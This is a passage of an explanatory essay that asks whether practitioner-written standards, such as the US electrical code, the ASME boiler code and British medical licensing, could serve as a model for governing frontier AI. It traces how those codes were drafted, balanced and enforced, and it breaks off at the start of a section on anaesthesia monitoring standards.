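# Technical standards written by practitioners, and whether they could govern frontier AI

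## What a practitioner-written standard is, and the argument for using the model in AI

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised group sets out how people should build, test or do something. Standards specify the pitch of screw threads, the format of web pages and the thickness of boiler plate. In many trades, the people who did the work, or who paid when it went wrong, wrote the standards first and governments adopted them later, as happened with the rules for wiring houses in the United States.

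Some researchers and company leaders want to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body funded by the AI industry and overseen by the US government (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for the same kind of body, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block a model's release; Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the two positions. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the fullest academic case for private standards.

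### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from a vocabulary guide by two of the main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" and aims for the best degree of order in a given context (ISO/IEC, 2004). The definition does not mention safety, so a committee could agree on a poor rule and it would still be a standard. A note to the definition, which Croatia's standards institute HZN reproduces, adds that standards should be based on science, technology and experience and should benefit the community, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement.

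The same guide defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests", which Mueller and Yoo point out falls short of unanimity. An older definition, in ISO (1976), was broader and required the consensus or general approval "of all interests affected by it". Under the current wording, somebody has to decide which interests are important, and much of the later argument about fairness in drafting depends on that decision.

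A law binds everyone it covers, whereas compliance with a standard is voluntary, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's summary of world trade rules. Legislators can make compliance mandatory by citing a standard in a statute. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, even if it is called a standard. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, classifies the "Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" as an internal framework. *Safety standards*, a discussion forum post on AI safety, blurs this distinction by using the term for a policy that a single AI developer follows once its system reaches some level of capability. No recognised body has to approve such a policy.

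Pledges and statements of principle are vaguer still. Dozens of organisations have promised that their AI will be fair, transparent and accountable, and critics call many of these promises "ethics washing" because nobody could tell whether a company had broken them. In Mueller and Yoo's view, a standard should turn a principle into a measure that an outsider can check. A professional licence, by contrast, applies to a person. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposes one for AI engineers, with required degrees, a code of practice and a board that could suspend or revoke the licence. The code would work much like a standard, but no standards committee has the board's power over an engineer's livelihood.

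### What standards are for, and what they prescribe

Some standards exist so that products work together. A train built for one track gauge cannot run on another, and a phone with its own wireless protocol cannot connect to other devices. Roberts and Ziosi observe in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that firms need little encouragement to adopt these standards because doing so is in their own interest. The protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core standards, are of this kind. In *IETF Mission Statement*, Alvestrand (2004) names interoperability as the benefit of an IETF standard and says that the IETF does not attempt to police its use.

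Safety standards mostly protect people other than the firm that pays for them. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and pollution is the textbook case. Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards against externalities typically need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. Cihon (2019) had predicted in *Standards for AI Governance* that companies would help write AI product standards for commercial reasons, but that without outside intervention standards might do little about the risks of developing the technology. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts, who described something close to this. They said that few organisations had adopted the international AI standards and that several leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. An AI model works without a shared protocol, so these companies had little reason to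 learn the committees' procedures. The interviews focused on bias in language models, so they are weaker evidence about other hazards, though the incentive looks the same.

This distinction weakens Mueller and Yoo's argument from past success. Many of their examples come from the internet and wireless networks, where a firm that ignored the standard hurt itself. They concede that a standard on algorithmic bias, for example, might cost a company money with no quick return.

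Standards and regulations also differ in what they prescribe. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage at which they intervene in a firm's activity. In a plant that processes chicken, a rule about design (they call it technology-based) might fix the equipment on the cooking line. A rule about results, or performance, might cap the bacteria in the finished meat. A rule about management lets the plant decide both but requires it to plan. The US Department of Agriculture chose the management approach for meat and poultry in 1996, because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points at which it can control them and set a limit for each point. It must then monitor those limits, correct any breach and its cause, and keep records. Inspectors can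 read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

Under Article 2.8 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments should specify performance rather than design wherever appropriate. This is harder for AI. A regulator can measure smoke from a chimney, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that any simple number captures the risks of an AI system. Coglianese and Lazer found that management rules suit cases where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the outcome, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend them for AI. A known weakness of these rules is what Schiff describes as superficial, checkbox compliance. They also depend on the firm being able to identify its own hazards, as a chicken plant can because it knows which bacteria to look for.

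### Who has to do what for a standard to be bottom-up

Different parties can start work on a standard, draft the text, decide that it is finished, pay for it and enforce it. People often blur these roles by calling private standards "bottom-up" and government rules "top-down". A standard is bottom-up when practitioners from more than one organisation fill the first three roles without an order from a public authority. Who pays and who enforces varies widely, even among standards that everyone would call bottom-up.

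| | Internet protocol | ISO standard | Developer's own safety framework | Rule of a brokerage self-regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Anyone with a proposal | Usually a national standards body | The company | The self-regulator |
| Who drafts | Volunteers in a working group | Experts, many from companies | Company staff | The self-regulator's staff |
| Who decides | The working group, by rough consensus | National bodies, one vote per country | Company leadership | The self-regulator, then a government agency |
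| Who pays | Participants' employers and sponsors | Participants' employers, members and buyers of the document | The company | The brokerage industry |
| Who enforces | Nobody | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The company | The self-regulator, under government supervision |

Internet protocols best fit the description of a practitioner-written standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes them, has no members, and anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. Its working groups settle questions by rough consensus rather than by vote, as ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, explains in a guide for newcomers. ISO standards fit it less well, since practitioners draft them but countries vote on them. Roberts and Ziosi report that the ISO process takes 18 to 36 months.

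A developer's safety framework fails the test even if working engineers wrote it, because one company fills all five roles. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, is a hybrid. The industry funds it and it enforces its own rules, but the government can approve or modify them, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

"Practitioner" is also ambiguous. It can mean the engineers who do the work, the companies that employ them, or the industry as a whole. These groups have different interests, so a standard written by one doesn't necessarily represent the others. Warden (2026), an engineer, argues in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* that engineers have little authority. Executives who want to ship self-driving software with deadly flaws can overrule any objection, and can easily replace an engineer who resigns in protest.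 Sharma's licence is meant to remedy this by giving engineers grounds to refuse orders that breach their profession's rules.

A company's interest can conflict with its industry's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the sector. Each firm still has a reason to skimp on safety, since its competitors would bear most of the harm. The industry may therefore want stricter rules than any member would adopt alone.

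Standards bodies handle this overlap in different ways. The IETF expects participants to act as individuals, even when their employers pay them to attend, although it is hard to see how anyone could verify that they do. Büthe and Alshadafan write in *The International Electrotechnical Commission* that the engineers who founded the IEC in 1906 often had a personal commercial stake in the outcome, and that it still relies for expertise and money on stakeholders who are mostly commercial. The best-known joint body in AI, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of companies, so anything it writes comes from employers, even if their engineers disagree with it.

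### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few companies do this because training takes enormous computing power and scarce specialists. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, which public agencies cannot match. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published their own frontier safety policies by December 2025.

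The models are also opaque, even to their developers. Engineers train a model using a process that adjusts billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers everything the model has learned, so developers find out what it does largely by testing it. Roberts and Ziosi note that some of its properties may appear only after people start to use it. There are correspondingly few agreed safety standards. Carmakers have ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a "lack of relevant standards in frontier AI safety".

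### The argument, premise by premise

The following argument for the practitioner model comes mostly from Mueller and Yoo, and Sharma adds a stricter account of enforcement. No single author makes the argument in exactly this form.

1. Knowledge: the people who do the work know its hazards, and the remedies, better than anyone else.
2. Feedback: failures come to light, and the drafters correct the rules in response.
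3. Balance: no single interest controls the drafting.
4. Enforcement: someone makes it costly to depart from the standard.
5. Where these four conditions hold, practitioner-written standards reduce harm.
6. Frontier AI meets the conditions, or institutions could make it meet them.

It follows that practitioner-written standards could reduce harm from frontier AI.

Drafters who lack knowledge will write down the wrong precaution, and strict compliance will only spread the mistake. Mueller and Yoo think this usually happens when governments set technical standards. They cite the Clipper Chip, a device the US government promoted in the 1990s to give the police access to encrypted communications. A researcher published serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government gave up within a few years. The case shows that outsiders can know too little, but insiders may too, since a developer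 could understand its models far better than any official and still not understand them well. Sharma replies that medicine began with crude rules against the worst practices and refined them over time, so a profession can set useful minimum standards before its science is mature.

Standards need feedback because first drafts are usually wrong. In many industries, the correction has come only after people died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that American drug makers needed approval before sale only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that aviation rules tightened after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Mueller and Yoo put more weight on feedback from the market, where firms try rival standards and buyers choose the better one, as they chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. That works when users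 notice the difference themselves, but a buyer who is happy with a product has no reason to notice the harm it does to somebody else. For safety, the drafters therefore need reports of actual failures, and the failures need to be small enough to learn from.

Balance matters because the people who know most may profit from leaving some of their knowledge out of a standard. Mueller and Yoo accept that large firms could shape a standard to burden smaller rivals or to suit industry at the public's expense. They answer that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application developers want different things, and they suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders. But they admit that knowledge and balance are hard to combine, because the deepest experts often have interests at odds with the public's, while those who could speak for the public tend to lack the technical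 fluency. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is already moving towards practices that fit the expertise of large companies and do too little to reduce harm. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted specialists whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

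Without enforcement, careful firms bear costs that their rivals avoid. Sharma would rely on licensing boards and malpractice suits. Mueller and Yoo prefer pressure to compulsion, including the threat of regulation, liability in court, public anger, and Federal Trade Commission action against firms that falsely claim to follow a standard. Most of these depend on the state, so a model that its defenders describe as private and voluntary relies on courts and regulators that are able and willing to act.

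The fifth premise is modest. Mueller and Yoo present standards as a "second-best" solution and compare them with regulation as it actually works, on the principle that a real institution should not be judged against an imaginary perfect one. This is reasonable, but even a standard that reduces harm more than a regulator would can leave more risk than the public should accept. How much that matters depends on how bad the worst failures of frontier AI could be.

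Without the sixth premise, the record of boilers and wiring has no bearing on AI. Its second half lets defenders grant that the conditions do not hold today and propose institutions to create them. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could grow into a standards and enforcement body like the electricity grid's. Lawfare lists what the Forum would need first: legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Concentration makes balance hard to achieve, because a few companies employ most of the people who could draft or criticise a technical rule. Opacity threatens knowledge and feedback, because developers who cannot trace a failure to its cause have little to write into the next edition of the standard.

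## How electrical and boiler codes are written, and what they achieved

The National Electrical Code sets the rules for wiring buildings in the United States. It first appeared in 1897, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit organisation, now revises it every three years. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has published a similar code for steam boilers since 1915. Practitioner-written standards should have their best chance of working in these two fields, because engineers can measure the hazards and the drafters included people who lost money when something burned or blew up.

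### How several electrical codes became one

Electric lighting spread quickly in the 1880s and caused many building fires. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), a short history by a former secretary of the code committee, reports that one group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured. Government inspectors were rare, so most inspectors worked for insurance companies, and some insurers wrote their own wiring rules.

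At the Chicago world's fair of 1893, the jute front of an electric lighting display kept catching fire. William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, came to fix the problem and soon afterwards founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes standards for electrical equipment and tests products against them. Electricians still needed rules for installing the equipment.

In 1890 the electric light companies' trade association met representatives of fourteen insurance organisations and the leading electrical manufacturers at Cape May, and together they set up a joint bureau to write a code. Insurance associations across the country accepted the code. The bureau's president then never called another meeting, so the insurers amended the rules without the electrical companies. William Brophy, an inspector who spoke for the light companies, gave this account in 1896 to the National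 Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, whose minutes survive. Brophy had reason to favour the light companies, but William McDevitt, an insurance man from Philadelphia, confirmed his account. McDevitt added that he had once proposed inviting the lighting companies to an inspectors' association and that some of the members had opposed it.

The 1896 conference was therefore the electrical companies' second attempt to regain a say in writing the rules. It met in New York on 18 and 19 March. Each delegate received a booklet that set five rule books side by side: those of the light companies, the fire underwriters and the factory insurers, and two from Britain. Only three of the five were American, although Earley describes five incompatible American codes. Pittsburgh also had its own manual. The confusion cost power companies money. C. H. Wilmerding, the president of the light companies' association,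 complained that they often had to throw out a large stock of material because the rules no longer allowed it.

The delegates discussed how much current a copper wire should be allowed to carry. Current heats a wire, and a wire that gets too hot can ruin its insulation or start a fire. For the thickest gauge, the light companies and the factory insurers allowed 175 amperes, while the fire underwriters allowed 218. A. E. Kennelly, a consulting engineer whose measurements were the basis for the lower figure, explained that it let the wire warm by about 10°C, and that the underwriters' figure let it warm by about 14°C. His rule of thumb was that a wire is safe if a person can keep a hand closed around it, which on a summer's day allows a rise of about 20°C. Both limits were therefore cautious, and the choice between them was largely about how much copper the customer should buy. S. D. Greene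 of General Electric said that customers did not want to spend more on copper than they had to.

Alfred Stone, an architect who called himself an outsider, asked whether the heat might slowly damage the insulation. Kennelly, the best-informed person in the room, knew of no danger at temperatures that a hand could bear, and he did not think the problem worth a rule. But the first edition of the code, the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, allowed 312 amperes in a wire with a weatherproof covering and only 210 in the same wire with rubber insulation. A note explained that the lower limit was meant to prevent the rubber from gradually deteriorating.

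### Who wrote the first edition

The minutes list 22 people. They came from fire insurers, electric light companies, street railways, telegraph and telephone companies, General Electric and Westinghouse, and from national associations of electrical engineers, architects and fire engineers. A city official from Pittsburgh attended as a non-voting adviser. Nobody represented an organisation of working electricians or the people who would live and work in the buildings.

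Stone also asked whether companies that made electrical equipment should belong to the new body. A small committee, which included Greene of General Electric, proposed letting manufacturers attend and speak but not vote on rules, and the conference agreed. It also removed the names of particular manufacturers from the text. One delegate objected to the general belief that manufacturers want to sell the poorest material they can. He argued that a high specification protects makers of good equipment from cheap competition. He was probably right, although the same motive could lead a manufacturer to ask for stricter rules than safety requires.

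The conference then gave the drafting to a committee of seven. Insurance organisations held three seats, and the light companies, street railways, electrical engineers and architects held the other four. The committee used the fire underwriters' existing rules as its base. It sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, Earley reports, and delegates from nine associations voted unanimously to recommend the result. The title page presents the code as the rules and requirements of the National Board of Fire Underwriters.

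Practitioners were only partly responsible for the electrical code. Engineers and power companies supplied much of the technical argument, but insurers held the most seats, provided the starting text and published the result. Insurers were also unusually well placed to judge how strict a rule should be, because they paid for fires but also needed customers. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company reminded the meeting that if nobody took the risk of building and wiring shops, "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums". He blamed strict official rules in London for stifling the trade there. A standards committee for AI would benefit from members who lose money both when a system does harm and when excessive caution keeps it off the market.

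The delegates disagreed about how much a code should explain. W. J. Jenks, who had worked on the 1890 code, wanted a short list of prohibitions, each beginning "Thou shalt not". Another speaker wanted full and explicit rules, because people in small places would have to apply them. The first edition mixes the two approaches. It bans generators from rooms with flammable gas, and also requires cans for oily waste to stand on legs three inches high. Where the drafters could not foresee every case, they left the decision to the inspector. For example, the inspector could give written permission for a generator without an insulated base if the installer grounded the frame.

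### How the code changes today

The NFPA began in 1896 with a meeting about sprinkler standards (NFPA, 2012) and took over the electrical code in 1911. A single committee handled the whole code until the workload grew too large. It then split into what became today's code-making panels, with a correlating committee to keep their work consistent (Johnston, 2020, *Origin Story*). More than 500 people now serve on the panels and the correlating committee as members or alternates.

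According to a notice in the Federal Register, the NFPA's procedure has four stages: public input, public comment, a meeting of the association's members, and a final decision by its Standards Council. The 2026 edition of the electrical code went through all four, as did one of its most disputed rules, section 625.54 on charging electric cars.

The rule concerned ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs), which compare the current that flows out to an appliance with the current that comes back. If some is missing, it may be passing through a person, so the device cuts the power. The ordinary type trips at about 5 milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere). The code already required GFCIs on sockets used for charging cars, and the new question was whether to require them for chargers wired permanently into a building. Those chargers contain their own protective device, which in public charging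 stations usually trips at 15 to 20 milliamperes.

Anyone may propose a change to the National Electrical Code. The 2026 edition drew more than 3,900 proposals, according to EC&M's *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code*. Proposal 1440 would extend the GFCI requirement to permanently wired chargers. According to a Motor Trend article quoted in the forum thread *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*, its author later said on a podcast that he had meant it as a joke. He eventually asked the panel to reverse it.

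**First draft.** The proposal went to Panel 12, which covers car chargers, cranes, lifts, X-ray equipment and computer rooms. Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat* explains that a simple majority can carry a motion at a panel's meeting, but the change must then win two-thirds in a written vote, called a letter ballot. The panel does not ballot proposals it rejects at the meeting, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development*. Proposal 1440 passed and went into the first draft.

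**Comments and second draft.** The public can comment on the first draft but cannot raise new ideas. Several commenters warned that the panel had not consulted the makers of car chargers, some of whose instructions forbid a GFCI on the supply circuit. The panel's second draft, in October 2024, went further than the first. It required an ordinary GFCI for permanently wired chargers at normal household voltage and a less sensitive type, which trips at up to 20 milliamperes, for those at higher voltage.

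The letter ballot followed in January 2025. To pass, a revision needed a majority of the panel's 21 eligible members and two-thirds of the ballots returned (Caldwell, 2025, *NEC® CMP-12 Second Draft FINAL Ballot Results (A2025)*). Two members did not vote, so the threshold was 13 of 19. The rule passed by 16 votes to 3.

None of the sixteen added a comment, but all three opponents explained their votes. Joseph Bablo wrote that the chargers' own protection made a second device redundant, and that power flowing back from a car into the building could damage that device. Douglas Burkett cited tests at the University of Delaware and predicted that ordinary GFCIs would make outdoor public charging more than ten times less reliable. Karl Reighard found no technical case for the extension. The correlating committee, which has 12 voting members, sent the whole code forward in March (Caldwell, 2025,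 *NEC® Second Draft Correlating Committee and Ballot to Forward FINAL Ballot Results*).

**Membership meeting.** Opponents of a second draft can give notice that they will ask the NFPA's members to change it, but they can only ask them to restore a comment or strike out a revision, according to the magazine Electrical Contractor. People who took part earlier can file this notice, although Clary, in *Fire Side Chat*, writes that those whose proposals failed must have pursued them through the later stages. NFPA (2025) lists five identical motions to strike out the charger rule, from Rodney McGee of the University of Delaware, a Tesla employee, an electric transport association and two smaller organisations. The organisers grouped them into one, which the meeting in Las Vegas rejected in June 2025. A small number of votes can decide the outcome of these meetings. In 2026 the members settled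 a dispute over fuel stations by 128 to 73, according to NFPA (2026). Steel-conduit makers had packed an earlier meeting with their supporters, which led to the Allied Tube case in the Supreme Court.

**Appeal.** Anyone dissatisfied with the outcome may appeal to the Standards Council. McGee did so in July on behalf of SAE International, the car industry's standards organisation. The full text appears in a post by an opponent of the rule, brycenesbitt (2025), in *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*. The appeal made three main arguments:

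- The panel had given no data to show that permanently wired chargers were hurting anyone.
- The devices did not work together. In field tests, certain models of electric school bus could not charge at all through an ordinary GFCI, and some cars tripped it unpredictably.
- The text did not match its explanation. The panel had said that the industry would have until January 2029 to develop suitable devices, but the wording applied that date only to higher-voltage chargers. Household chargers would have had no such delay.

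At the hearing in August, a representative of Schneider Electric defended the rule. He said that a fifth of public chargers are broken and that the technicians who repair them need protection. Schneider makes circuit breakers and stood to sell more equipment under the rule. The carmakers and charging companies that opposed it also had a financial interest, because the rule would raise their costs. The only detailed account of the hearing comes from an opponent of the rule, who thought his argument was weak.

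The Council upheld the appeal on 20 August, finding "a clear and substantial basis upon which to overturn" the result. The decision removed the requirement for permanently wired chargers, as Snyder, an electrical foreman, announced to other electricians. The Council issued the 2026 edition the same day, which took effect on 9 September, according to Hofkin in *The Coordination Between Model Codes and Standards*.

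The appeal did not end the dispute. Another section of the code requires GFCIs for many outdoor circuits, and inspectors disagreed about whether it covered car chargers. The Council had told a task group to investigate, and the group reported failed inspections and contradictory rulings from inspectors in the same office. It proposed an interim amendment to say that only sockets needed GFCI protection. The amendment failed at Panel 12 in 2026, according to a committee member's comment in *NEC® CC Proposed TIA No. 1892 FINAL CC BALLOT RESULTS* (Caldwell, 2026). The task group expects the argument over GFCIs to continue in the revision for 2029, which opened for proposals in September 2025, weeks after the previous edition came out (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2025).

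This episode is only partly reassuring about the knowledge condition. The panel had plenty of electrical expertise, but it missed or discounted what charger makers knew about their own products. Reighard complained of a similar problem with separate rules for other electric vehicles, saying that the panel had moved into new areas without members who understood them. The procedure let outsiders supply the missing knowledge, but only at the last stage. Those outsiders included Honda, Rivian and a national standards organisation, and a small firm with the same evidence might not have got as far.

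Feedback worked better in an earlier dispute over air conditioning. The 2020 edition extended GFCIs to outdoor air-conditioning units, and by Burkett's account some new homes in Texas could not be cooled reliably in summer. EC&M's *NFPA Makes Ruling on Three TIAs Related to Sec. 210.8(F)* (2021) reported that the NFPA considered three interim amendments in 2021 and passed one. The contractors still wanted more time in 2025, when their trade association, ACCA, lost its own appeals. In both disputes the drafters heard quickly about equipment that shut off for no good reason. Nobody files a complaint when a GFCI prevents an electrocution, so complaints alone tend to make such a rule look worse than it is.

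### The arithmetic of a balanced committee

The NFPA's balance rule normally limits any one interest to a third of a committee's voting seats. The interests include manufacturers, users, installers, labour, testing laboratories, insurers and the authorities that enforce the code.

On a 12-member panel, each interest can hold at most four seats, and a revision needs eight votes to reach two-thirds if everyone votes. Four manufacturers cannot pass a rule by themselves, or block one if the other eight members support it. Two interests with four seats each can pass a rule against the wishes of everyone else.

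Turnout affects the result because the two-thirds requirement counts only returned ballots. An interim amendment, which changes the code between editions, needs three-quarters.

| Vote on a 12-member panel | Yes votes needed | Can one interest (4 seats) block it? | Can two interests (8 seats) pass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision, all 12 vote | 8 | No, the other 8 are enough | Yes |
| Ordinary revision, one member outside those interests does not vote | 8 of 11 | Yes, only 7 others are left | Yes |
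| Interim amendment, all 12 vote | 9 | Yes, only 8 others are left | No |

A single absence can therefore let a united interest block a change. When Panel 12 voted on car chargers, two of its 21 members did not vote. The cap allows an interest seven seats on a panel of that size, and seven united opponents would have left only 12 yes votes, one short of the threshold. Even with full attendance, an interest that holds a third of the seats needs just one ally to block a change. The rule is better at stopping one group from imposing a requirement than at stopping it from preserving an old one, which matters in a field where the hazards change quickly.

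The cap also depends on putting people in the right category. A consultant may sit as an independent expert while a manufacturer pays for advice on the question before the committee. The NFPA asks members to declare such arrangements, and the correlating committee's minutes for January 2025 record none (NFPA, 2025). The committee that drafted the first edition would have broken today's rule, since insurers held three of its seven seats. When Stone proposed adding the conference's chairman to that committee, who, like Brophy, came from the light companies, Brophy offered to give up his seat so that the companies would not seem to have too much influence.

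### Boilers

A steam boiler holds water well above its normal boiling point, and the pressure keeps most of it liquid. If the shell splits, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam almost at once. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died.

Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, before engineers had written a uniform code, and Ohio followed with its own rules in 1911. Boiler makers faced the prospect of a different design for every state. That year ASME's president, E. D. Meier, a boiler manufacturer, appointed a committee to write a uniform code. Its seven members were two boiler makers, a maker of boiler materials, two professors, a consulting engineer and an engineer from an insurance company. Manufacturers had three of the seven seats, the same share as insurers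 had on the electrical committee. ASME published the code in 1915, and states began to adopt it.

For boilers, public rules came first, and the prospect of many incompatible ones gave the industry a reason to agree on a standard. This departs partly from the pattern in which practitioners write a standard and governments adopt it later. The electrical companies in 1896 also wanted uniformity, though they wanted it mostly from insurers.

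The code turned the strength of a boiler into a calculation that an inspector could check:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

P is the highest pressure allowed, S the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the inside radius of the shell and F a safety factor, normally 5 for a new boiler. For half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the formula gives a limit of about 147 pounds per square inch. Without the safety factor, the calculated bursting pressure is about 733 pounds per square inch, which leaves a large margin for poor steel, corrosion and mistakes.

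Engineers could not find every defect with a formula. In a lap seam, one plate overlaps the next, and cracks could grow between the plates where inspectors could not see them. The code required a different joint on larger boilers, with the plates edge to edge and metal straps riveted over both sides. Engineers understood which design produced the cracks, so they could rule it out instead of having to detect each crack.

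### How much harm the codes prevented

American boilers and wiring are far safer than they were in 1900, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the codes. Histories of the boiler code commonly give a figure of about 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910. Disasters like Brockton later became rare. But the 10,000 is a total, not a rate, and the number of boilers in use grew throughout those years.

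Other changes in the same period may also have reduced boiler explosions. Insurers had inspected boilers since the 1860s, steel improved, and welding eventually replaced riveted seams. Factories also switched from steam engines to electric motors, which removed many boilers from crowded workplaces. A convincing estimate of the code's effect would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted it early and states that adopted it late. Without that comparison, the best evidence for the code is that it ruled out known causes of failure, such as thin plate and lap seams. It very likely saved lives, but this evidence doesn't show how many.

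The electrical code has the same problem. Earley's count of 23 mills out of 65 shows how bad things were for one group of insurers, but he gives no later count to compare it with. Figures for modern fires are easier to find but just as hard to interpret. Home fires of all kinds in the United States fell by about half between 1980 and the 2010s, but during that time fewer people smoked and more homes had smoke alarms. Better wiring rules could explain much or little of any fall in electrical fires over the same period.

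The record on electrocution is more informative. From the early 1970s, successive editions of the code required GFCIs outdoors, then in bathrooms, garages and kitchens. Accidental electrocutions in US death records fell from roughly 1,100 a year in the 1970s to about 400 a year in the early 2000s, although the country used much more electricity by then. Earley credits GFCIs with saving "countless lives".

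They probably saved many of the 700 or so, but not all. The code applies mainly to new wiring, and new homes typically add only one or two per cent to the housing stock each year. Fifteen years after a rule came in, only about a fifth of homes would have been built under it, though renovation would have brought some older homes under it too. Many electrocutions also happen at work, where federal safety rules were introduced in the same decade and power tools became better insulated.

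The fall in hair dryer deaths is much stronger evidence than the long decline in all electrocutions, and it concerns a product standard that dealt with one well-understood hazard. A dryer that falls into a bath can kill even when its switch is off. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, counted about 16 such deaths a year in the United States in the early 1980s. From 1987, UL's standard required protection against immersion when a dryer was switched off, and from 1991 whether it was on or off. By the 2000s these deaths had become very rare. Bathroom GFCIs must have prevented some deaths. But people replace hair dryers every few years, so the new requirement reached most homes quickly, and deaths fell soon after it came in. The hazard was also narrow enough for its deaths to be counted separately.

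## How medical colleges and engineering societies govern their own members

Electrical and boiler codes set rules for equipment. Doctors and some engineers also write rules for practitioners, covering who may practise, how they must behave and when they must stop. An inspector can check a boiler before it is lit, but nobody can check an operation before it is performed, so the profession vets the surgeon instead.

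### The parts of a licensing system

A licence is legal permission to do a certain kind of work. Applicants normally need approved training and must pass an examination. Licence holders must follow a code of conduct, and in some professions colleagues periodically review their work, which is called peer review. A disciplinary body can suspend people who don't meet these requirements or take away their licence.

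| | British doctor | American professional engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A medical school that the General Medical Council approves, then years of specialist training | Usually an accredited four-year degree and four years of experience |
| Examination | University finals, then a medical college's examination | Two national examinations, one on fundamentals and one on practice |
| Licence | General Medical Council | A state board |
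| Code of conduct | General Medical Council | The state board, often in words close to those of the engineers' national society |
| Peer review | Yearly appraisal, with a decision every five years on whether the licence continues | References from other engineers at the start, little afterwards |
| Removal | A separate tribunal, after the council brings a case | The state board |

According to Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, licensing authorities arose because clients could not tell qualified engineers from others offering the same service. Parnas, a computer scientist, has argued for decades that software developers need licences too. He emphasizes what he calls demand-side legislation, which reserves certain work for licence holders. Without it, clients can hire unlicensed people, and losing a licence has little effect on a practitioner.

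The same law also keeps competitors out. A profession that controls entry can use its power to protect its members' incomes, as American engineers did when their code of ethics banned competition on price.

### Colleges and the council in Britain

In Britain, the medical royal colleges and the General Medical Council (GMC) divide the work of governing doctors. The colleges are membership bodies for particular specialties, such as surgery, anaesthesia and general practice. They write the curricula for specialist training, set examinations and publish advice on treatment. A college can expel a member but cannot stop anyone from practising medicine.

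Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) in 1858 to keep the register of doctors. According to the GMC's *Medical students*, it also decides which universities may award medical degrees. It sets the professional standards that doctors must meet throughout their careers, investigates complaints, and brings the serious ones to a hearing. Since 2012, a tribunal service has decided whether to suspend doctors or strike them off the register. The GMC funds this service, but it runs separately from the GMC's investigators.

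In medical training, specialists supply the knowledge, and the General Medical Council (GMC), which has legal power, decides whether their rules are good enough. A doctor who wants to become a general practitioner must pass the assessments of the Royal College of General Practitioners. According to its regulations, the college developed these assessments to meet the GMC's standards for curricula. For hospital physicians, JRCPTB, a joint board of three colleges, monitors the quality of training, while the GMC approves the curricula and the training posts.

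### The anaesthesia monitoring standards

The best-documented success of a standard for doctors' conduct comes from the United States. In *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, Eichhorn (2020) recalls that in the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the doctors at Harvard Medical School's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 per cent of the malpractice payouts. The hospitals' own insurer took the problem to the nine heads of anaesthesia. A committee led by Eichhorn, an anaesthetist, then studied every anaesthesia claim from 1976 to 1984.

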